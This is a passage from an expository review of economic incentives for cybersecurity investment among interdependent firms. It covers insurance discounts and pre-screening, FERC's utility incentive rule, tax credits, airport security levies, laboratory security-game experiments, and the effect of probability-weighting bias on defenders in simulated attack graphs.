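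A due-care rule also requires fewer inspections, because the regulator measures investment only after a breach. If it inspects all three firms each time one of them has a breach, the cost averages about 2,900 dollars a year per firm. The inspector has to reconstruct what security was in place before the breach, and a firm may tidy up its records first. The regulator must also know the optimal investment to set the standard. If it sets the standard somewhat too low, firms will invest too little and still avoid the charge.

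### Insurance premiums

An insurance premium that is lower for firms with better security is also a transfer that depends on investment. *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2018) describes a contract in which the firm pays a base premium p, less a discount of α for each unit of security the insurer measures, and the insurer covers a share β of the firm's losses. The insurer measures security by pre-screening, an assessment before the contract begins, which may contain random errors.

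The discount has to do two jobs, because coverage reduces a firm's own reason to invest. In the three-firm example, a firm keeps buying until

(1 − β) · 2f_i = 200,000 − α

Suppose the insurer covers half of each loss. Without a discount, each firm buys 0.402 units of security instead of 0.576. A discount of $100,000 per unit only brings each firm back to 0.576 units, and reaching the optimum takes $150,000 per unit. With full coverage, the discount has to equal the entire price of the security.

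#### Competing insurers

An insurer in a competitive market offers a discount equal to what it saves on claims. When firm 1's expected loss is 100,000 dollars and its insurer covers half, more investment by firm 1 reduces the insurer's claims at a rate of 100,000 dollars per unit. A discount at that rate returns firm 1's investment to its level without insurance. The insurer has no reason to offer more, because the rest of the benefit goes to firms 2 and 3 and their insurers. Even if insurers measure investment perfectly, competition therefore only returns these firms to the investment they would make without insurance.

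*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) reports that in most models insurance gives firms no added incentive to protect themselves, and some firms buy it instead of security. It suggests that this may justify fines and rebates, compulsory insurance or minimum levels of investment. Khalili and colleagues review one exception, a competitive market where firms invest more if insurers can observe their investment, but not otherwise.

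#### A single insurer

An insurer that covers every firm saves on all the claims that an extra unit of security investment prevents. Khalili and colleagues prove that with two firms that are not risk-averse, a single profit-seeking insurer leads both to invest the socially optimal amount, even if joining is voluntary. They call this selling commitment, because each firm agrees to invest more in return for the other doing the same. The result holds even if the insurer's pre-screening of each firm's investment is very noisy, as long as it is right on average.

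The firms may still be worse off. Suppose there are only two of the identical firms.

| | Total cost per firm (dollars) |
|---|---|
| No insurance | 253,506 |
| Social optimum, before premiums | 247,203 |
| A firm that refuses while the other is insured | 272,684 |

If firm 2 refuses, the insurer's most profitable contract with firm 1 offers generous coverage and requires only 0.576 units of investment, compared with 0.768 without insurance. Firm 2 then has to invest more to protect itself. Because refusing is so expensive, the insurer can charge each firm until its total cost reaches 272,684 dollars, about 19,200 more than without an insurer. The insurer earns about 51,000 dollars a year, four times what the two firms save by investing optimally.

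This insurer achieves optimal investment, voluntary participation and a surplus at once because it can make leaving unattractive. If a firm leaves a regulator's scheme, the remaining firms keep protecting one another in the resulting equilibrium, and the leaver benefits. If a firm leaves the insurer, the insurer has the remaining firm invest less, which reduces that benefit. The insurer could no longer make leaving unattractive if a rival offered firm 2 a contract.

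#### What pre-screening adds

The result is weaker for real customers, who buy insurance largely because they dislike risk. A risk-averse firm invests in security partly because it fears a large loss, and insurance reduces that fear. Khalili and colleagues show that a single risk-averse firm with no neighbours never invests more with insurance than without it, even if the insurer measures its security perfectly.

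When two risk-averse firms protect each other, the effect of insurance on their total security investment depends on how accurately the insurer can measure that investment. Without pre-screening, total investment is no higher than it would be with no insurance. With perfect pre-screening, it is at least as high, provided that security reduces losses quickly enough relative to its cost and the two firms' costs are similar. When pre-screening is imperfect, errors in the assessment make the firm's discount uncertain. The insurer has to compensate the firm for that risk, so it relies less on the discount when measurement is poor.

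Pre-screening also costs money. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* reports that security assessments cost 20,000 to 25,000 dollars around 2000, which is more than the scheme saves per firm in the three-firm example. Khalili and colleagues expect automated measurements from the internet to make accurate assessment easier. Insurers also shape investment directly. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* notes that insurance contracts increasingly include prevention requirements and security services.

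One insurer can account for spillovers only if it covers the firms that protect one another, but a single attack is likely to hit those firms together. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* identifies simultaneous claims as a major concern for insurers.

### Schemes in use

#### Electric utilities in the United States

In 2021, Congress directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales and transmission, to reward utilities for investing in cybersecurity. FERC did so through Order No. 893, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023), which took effect that July. An investment qualifies if it materially improves security and no law or mandatory standard already requires it.

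FERC had proposed two rewards. The first would have added two percentage points to the return on equity that a utility may earn on the investment. The second lets a utility treat security expenses like a long-lived asset, recovering them from customers over several years and earning a return on the balance. The American Public Power Association reports that the final rule kept only the second reward, for up to five years.

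The reward is small. Suppose a utility spends 2 million dollars, recovers it evenly over five years and earns 10 percent a year on the unrecovered balance. It receives at most 600,000 dollars in returns, and much of that only compensates it for waiting to get its money back. The extra two percentage points would have added about 120,000 dollars.

By September 2024, no utility had applied for FERC's cybersecurity incentives, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). The law firm thought the reward was too low for the effort, since other parties can contest an application and the legal fees could then exceed the reward. It saw no clear sign that FERC planned to revise the rule.

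FERC bases its reward on what a utility spends, regardless of how much other utilities benefit. It approved two kinds of investment in advance: joining a government programme for sharing information about threats, and monitoring the utility's own network. Rewarding the first comes close to rewarding an externality, because one member's data can warn the others. The utility's customers pay for both, even when other utilities benefit. The order excludes investments related to sales at market prices, although Morgan Lewis points out that a cyberattack on generators could cause a major disturbance across the grid.

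#### Tax credits

A tax credit for security spending is a subsidy at a single rate, so it also doesn't vary with how much each firm protects others. In the example with three smaller firms, the ideal subsidy is 60 percent of the price for firms 1 and 2 but only a third for firm 3. A credit of 50 percent for everyone still achieves 90 percent of the possible saving. It makes firm 3 invest far too much and the other two too little, but total investment is nearly right.

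This credit costs taxpayers about 15,900 dollars a year and saves the firms 4,910, so it is worthwhile only if raising each tax dollar costs the economy less than about 31 cents beyond the dollar itself. A single rate does worse when spillovers are concentrated. In the example where all three firms rely on firm 1's system, the ideal subsidy is two thirds of the price of firm 1's security spending, and a credit for spending by firms 2 and 3 that protects only themselves would be wasted.

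#### Airport security

Governments largely set airport security by mandate, so the payments mainly determine who bears the cost. Kuper, Massacci and colleagues, in *Who Should Pay for Interdependent Risk?* (2020), put security at about 35 percent of airports' operating costs. They report a US tax of $5.60 per passenger for each flight segment, with the federal government paying most of the rest. European charges range from 5 to 7 euros per passenger. Some states, such as Germany and Italy, collect the money and distribute it to airports, while in other countries, such as France and the United Kingdom, airports charge passengers directly.

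These levies do not reward an airport for protecting others, because the amount per passenger is the same regardless of how good its security is. The Reason Foundation's *Airport Policy and Security Newsletter #55* describes two positions in the dispute over whether the levies are fair. Airlines generally favour treating security as national defence, which all taxpayers should fund. The other position treats it as insurance, which the people who use a risky service should buy.

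Kuper and colleagues simulated 186 European airports, using the flights between them to estimate how much each one's security protects the others. When a flat levy funded the level of security that minimised total cost, the burden was unfair because passengers at small airports paid more than those airports would have charged on their own. In some simulations, closer links between airports led the regulator to ask large airports to pay less and small ones disproportionately more.

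Kuper and colleagues also simulated remote control towers, which let one centre manage several small airports. The towers linked only small and medium-sized airports more closely, but almost every large airport had to spend several hundred thousand euros more. A payment based on spillovers would therefore need updating whenever the network changed. They add that there is still no generally agreed way to measure how much one organisation's security affects another's, and a regulator would have to measure that effect before it could pay for it.

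## How people respond to the transfers

The transfers described so far are designed for firms that find the investment that minimizes their total cost and expect other firms to do the same. Economists test such assumptions in laboratory experiments, where volunteers, usually students, play a simplified game for real money. Some experiments use security games, and others use general public goods games, which have the same free-rider problem.

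### Security games without transfers

Theory alone does not settle which equilibrium people will reach in Kunreuther and Heal's airline game. Vecon Lab's *Security Coordination Game Experiment* is a classroom version in which each player decides whether to buy something like a luggage scanner, which is worthwhile only if enough others buy too. Hess, Holt and Smith (2007) ran experiments on a game of this kind in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*. Groups often failed to reach the high-security equilibrium when everyone chose at the same time. They did better when players could decide when to move and see earlier choices, and when each player's own investment would prevent the largest single threat to that player. A regulator might therefore get some firms to follow others just by publishing which firms have already invested.

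In other security games, the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest, although everyone would be better off if all did. Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, compared a two-person game of this type with deterministic payoffs to repeated security games with random losses. Players could learn what their partner had done in only some versions. Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007), in *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, report that whether players could learn this affected investment even more than the randomness did. A threat to stop cooperating if a firm cuts its spending also works only if the other firms notice the cut.

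Firms may also misjudge how much others invest. Sutter reports network experiments in which players gained more from acting when others acted too. Players responded to the average behaviour of their own contacts instead of inferring the average for the whole population. Well-connected people appear in many others' circles, which pushed activity up. The bias persisted even when players had opportunities to learn.

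### Subsidies in the laboratory

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, tested subsidies in a security game. In the basic version, each of seven students received 30 cents a round and risked losing 24 cents of it. A student could pay 4 cents to cut the chance of a loss from 40 to 38 percent if nobody else paid, or from 28 to 8 percent if all six others did. Paying was worthwhile only if at least five others also paid.

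One subsidy halved the price for everyone, and the other paid the full price for two of the seven players. Shafran left those two out of the group and set the odds for the remaining five as if the two had invested. Ninety-five students played in fifteen groups, and the table covers the first fifteen rounds.

| Version | Others who must invest before investing pays | Share of players who invested |
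|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 5 of 6 | 37% |
| Half price for everyone | 3 of 6 | 63% |
| Free for two players | 3 of the remaining 4 | 43% of the other five |

The half-price subsidy raised investment by 26 percentage points. Paying for two players raised investment among the others by only 6 to 9 points, which could be a chance difference between groups. The two subsidies cost about the same per investment (50 and 52 investments per dollar). But each investment beyond those expected without a subsidy cost about 5 cents, more than the 4-cent price of investing, because part of the money paid for investments that players would have made anyway.

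Neither subsidy was large enough to remove the bad equilibrium. A player saves only about half a cent by investing when nobody else does, so it would take a subsidy of just over 3.5 cents to make investing worthwhile whatever the others do. The experimenter would have needed to pay five players to tip the group. The weak result for two free places therefore shows what happens when a regulator pays too few firms, and is not evidence against tipping.

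Groups reached one of the two equilibria in only about 3 percent of rounds. When Shafran made investing free and changed the odds to keep expected payoffs the same, the figure rose to 10 percent, but it fell to 4 percent when the original game resumed. Players who had not invested were about 9 percentage points more likely to invest after a loss, but players were no more likely to invest when doing so would have been their best choice in the previous round. If firms behave this way, a loss-based charge may have little effect on a firm until it has a breach.

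Falkinger's rule of rewarding contributions above the average did better in public goods experiments. *A simple mechanism for the efficient provision of public goods* (Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues, 2000) compared this balanced rule with a control treatment in which participants had a strong incentive to free-ride. In the working-paper version, Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter report that the rule immediately brought large efficiency gains in many different settings, and that the Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour fairly well. The rule is easy for participants to follow because they only have to respond to a fixed reward per unit.

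None of these experiments includes an attacker who adapts. In *Coping with Digital Extortion*, Chen studied defenders who choose whether to invest in security and whether to pay a ransom. When an intervention made defenders more willing to invest or to refuse payment, attackers lowered their ransoms, which weakened the intervention's effect. Chen concludes that it is hard for any intervention to raise a community's investment by much. Tests of a penalty for paying ransoms supported the model behind this conclusion.

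### Finding an equilibrium through proposals

Mechanisms that rely on firms' proposals are harder to play. *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012) compared Walker's 1981 mechanism, Yan Chen's, and an earlier one by Kim. Prices respond much less strongly to other participants' requests in Kim's mechanism than in Chen's. Nine groups of three students used each mechanism for 40 rounds to choose the amount of a public good. The best amount was 9 units, which would give each group a surplus of 243 experimental dollars. The students knew only their own benefits but could try out messages on a calculator. The table covers the last ten rounds.

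| Mechanism | Average distance from 9 units | Surplus from the good | Average budget imbalance | Participants worse off than without the good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 5.1 | 100 | 0 | 28% |
| Kim | 3.1 | 186 | 43 | 6% |
| Chen | 3.0 | 189 | 947 | 43% |

Walker's mechanism always balanced its budget but never converged. Chen's came closest to its equilibrium, but its average budget imbalance was almost four times the surplus that the good could produce. The imbalance came from the strong price response that makes the mechanism converge. If one student asked for one unit more than in equilibrium, the price for each of the others fell by 21 experimental dollars per unit, although the equilibrium prices were only 4, −2 and 10, and each of their taxes fell by about 200. Reducing the response in extra sessions did not improve the results.

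None of the three mechanisms led participants to the right taxes, though Van Essen and colleagues judge Kim's the best overall. Like Walker's mechanism, the externality mechanism balances its budget and has other participants set each person's prices, so it may have the same problem.

Groves and Ledyard's mechanism, which charges participants for asking for more or less than the others, has a better record. Chen and Plott (1996) varied the size of this charge, and according to Healy, participants converged to equilibrium quickly when it was large. They seemed to respond to the whole history of play, since a model based on all earlier rounds predicted their choices better than one based only on the last round. Van Essen and colleagues report that participants have also converged to equilibrium in many experiments with the family of mechanisms that includes the pivotal mechanism. However, those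 equilibria are not fully efficient.

The participants who ended up worse off had no way to leave. McEvoy let people opt out in a game where a group provides a public good if enough members join. In theory, everyone should rush to opt out first and leave the remaining people to pay. Participants came closer to doing this when free-riders gained much more than members. In the earlier example with six members and four outsiders, an outsider pays little more than a third of what a member pays, so a rush to leave seems likely.

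### When firms misjudge risks

People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, which economists call probability weighting. A common formula, which Drazen Prelec published in 1998, turns a true probability p into a perceived one:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

At α = 1 a person sees probabilities correctly, and a smaller α means a stronger bias. With α = 0.6, a 5 percent chance feels like 14.5 percent and a 90 percent chance feels like 77 percent.

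In the example with three identical firms, suppose each firm faces one possible breach, which would cost it 1 million dollars. If the firms misjudge the chance of a breach, with α = 0.6, each buys 0.50 units of security without a transfer scheme, compared with 0.576 for unbiased firms. They buy less because, although they overestimate the risk, they underestimate how much another unit would reduce it. Each firm's true total cost rises from 215,129 to about 235,500 dollars.

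The usual subsidy of 100,000 dollars per unit then leads each firm to buy 0.805 units, slightly more than the optimal 0.749. Each firm's true cost falls by about 34,500 dollars to about 201,000 dollars, which is more than twice the saving with unbiased firms. A regulator that knew α could reach the optimum with a smaller subsidy of about 87,900 dollars per unit.

#### Where people put their defences

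In *Network defense and behavioral biases* (2021), Woods, Abdallah and colleagues tested whether probability weighting affects how people spread a security budget. Ninety-one students at Purdue University played ten rounds on each of five networks. In each round, a student divided 24 units of defence among the network's links, and a computerised attacker then took the weakest route to a target. The researchers used a separate task to estimate each student's probability-weighting parameter, α. A fifth of the students had an α of at least 0.95, and another fifth were below 0.64.

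In one network, every route to the target ran through a single shared link. Putting all 24 defense units on that link would stop 73 percent of attacks, compared with 55 percent if they were spread evenly over all five links. Only 26 percent of students put all their units on the shared link. A biased defender overvalues the first few units on an unprotected link, but about 40 percent of students put less on the shared link than even a strong bias would explain.

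Woods and colleagues found other habits that help explain this. Many students spread their units evenly whatever the layout. Others preferred to stop the attacker early or late on the route, although position made no difference to the result. After accounting for these habits, the researchers found that students with an α closer to 1 put significantly more units on the shared link in two of three networks. In a network with one long and one short route, the effect was the opposite of what was predicted. Woods and colleagues suspect that their estimate of α partly measures cognitive ability.

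There is only weak evidence that students do worse than security staff. In a review cited by Woods and colleagues, professionals came closer to standard theory than students in only one of thirteen studies. Another study they cite found systematic biases among security professionals. In their own experiment, students improved somewhat with practice on some networks, but ten rounds were probably too few for them to learn fully.

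### Biased defenders in simulated systems

The students made mistakes about where to spend, and a subsidy for total spending would not correct them. In *TASHAROK* (2022), Abdallah, Woods and colleagues study transfers that depend on where defenders spend. Each defender divides a fixed security budget among the links of an attack graph, and the attacker takes the most vulnerable route to each target. Because budgets are fixed and taxes come out of separate funds, the transfers change only how defenders divide their budgets. The social optimum is the best use of all the budgets combined.

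Bias can raise total expected losses, as in a chain of three firms where an intruder can reach firm 2 only through firm 1, and firm 3 only through firm 2. Each firm has one unit to spend, and each unit spent on a link cuts the chance of getting through it by 63 percent. If all three units go on the first link, each firm has a 5 percent chance of a breach. If each firm instead protects the link leading to its own system, the chances are 37, 14 and 5 percent for firms 1, 2 and 3, and total expected losses are 3.7 times as high.

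An unbiased firm 2 would be equally safe with its unit on either link, so the best plan would also be an equilibrium. With one unit already on the first link, the true chance of a breach is 14 percent on either choice. But a biased firm 2 with α = 0.6 perceives a 22 percent chance if it adds its unit to the first link and 14 percent if it protects its own link. It therefore protects its own link, which does nothing for firm 1. Abdallah and colleagues show that any degree of bias has this effect.

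They then simulated two defenders in each of four systems: a network of solar generators and vehicle chargers, an industrial control system, an online shop, and an internet telephone service. They based the chances of attack on published software flaws. The table shows how many times higher the social cost is without the scheme than with it.

| System | Unbiased defenders | Strongly biased defenders (α = 0.4) |
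|---|---|---|
| Distributed energy | 1.0 | 3 |
| Industrial control | 2.3 | 180 |
| E-commerce | 1.04 | 450 |
| Internet telephony | 1.7 | 390 |

Nearly all of the gain from the transfers comes from correcting the defenders' bias. In the energy system, the two defenders' networks hardly affect each other, so unbiased defenders need no transfer scheme.

These results come from simulations, so no one actually faced a tax. Abdallah and colleagues calculated the equilibrium and the optimum, and assumed that the scheme would move defenders from one to the other. The ratios also depend heavily on the budgets, because risk falls exponentially with spending. In the chain of three firms, the ratio rises from 3.7 to about 1,000 if each firm has a budget of four units instead of one. An α of 0.4 is also a strong bias, since four fifths of the Purdue students had an α of 0.64 or more.

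The regulator may be biased too. In a small example where both defenders have α = 0.5, Abdallah and colleagues find that an unbiased regulator cuts the social cost 205-fold relative to the worse equilibrium, but a regulator with the same bias as the defenders cuts it only 30-fold.

#### Do biased defenders pay more tax?

Abdallah and colleagues argue that a biased firm pays more under the externality mechanism because it perceives a larger benefit from security. Their theorem assumes that the attacker's chance of success on each link is at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, but their tax formula supports the claim only when that chance is much smaller. The table applies the formula to a firm that could lose $1 million through a single link.

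| Chance that an attack succeeds | Tax on an unbiased firm (dollars) | Tax on a firm with α = 0.6 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 367,879 | 220,728 |
| 10% | 230,259 | 190,174 |
| 5% | 149,787 | 167,956 |
| 1% | 46,052 | 123,125 |

The biased firm pays more only when the chance is below about 6.4 percent. Above that, it underestimates what additional security is worth.

#### The budget deficit

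Abdallah and colleagues also state that the externality mechanism can run a deficit, although the original version always balances. Their example has two unbiased firms in a chain. Each firm's tax is reduced by a budget term, which measures how much the firm would gain from having more to invest. Suppose each firm has one unit to spend and 1 million dollars at risk. At the optimum, another unit invested in the first link is worth 135,335 dollars to each firm, and each firm's tax is then 270,671 dollars minus its budget term. If that term is 400,000 dollars, the regulator pays each firm 129,329 dollars and runs a deficit.

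The budget term depends on the regulator's prices, however, because a firm gains more from a larger budget if the regulator pays it more for each unit. In the original mechanism, the personal prices for any one firm's investment must sum to zero. Under that rule, each budget term here would be $270,671 and both taxes would be zero. Abdallah and colleagues do not impose the rule, so their example shows that a regulator could overpay, not that it must. These two firms need no transfer in any case, because the optimum is already an equilibrium.

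They conclude more broadly that no tax scheme can guarantee both the optimum and a weakly balanced budget in every security game, even with compulsory participation. Showing that two mechanisms run deficits does not prove this, and the compulsory balanced subsidy is a counterexample when the regulator knows the costs and risks. Naghizadeh and Liu's impossibility proof also assumes that firms are free to leave.

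The pivotal mechanism can run a deficit, as Abdallah and colleagues find. Suppose three firms each have two units to spend and 1 million dollars at risk, and the best plan splits the six units equally between two links that together block every route. Each firm's budget lowers the other two firms' combined expected losses by about 171,000 dollars. The mechanism pays each firm that amount and collects nothing.

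#### Would biased firms accept higher taxes?

In the simulations, strongly biased defenders would accept higher taxes than unbiased ones because their own choices leave them much worse off without the scheme. The amount a defender would pay also depends on its position. In the chain of three firms with one unit and $1 million at risk each, firm 1 would pay up to $318,000 to have the optimum instead of the biased equilibrium, and firm 2 would pay up to $86,000. Firm 3 would pay nothing because its risk is 5 percent either way.

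These limits come from the weaker participation test, which compares the scheme with no scheme. They are also based on true losses, which a biased firm misjudges. In the example with three identical firms, a balanced scheme at the optimum saves a firm with α = 0.6 about 35,700 dollars a year compared with no scheme, but the firm would estimate the saving at about 25,000 dollars. An unbiased firm saves 15,343 dollars.

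If the biased firm leaves while the other two keep to the scheme and minimise their true joint cost, its true cost falls by a further 35,300 dollars, compared with 25,204 for an unbiased firm. The biased firm would estimate this gain at about 46,000 dollars. In this example, bias increases both a firm's benefit from the scheme and its incentive to leave.
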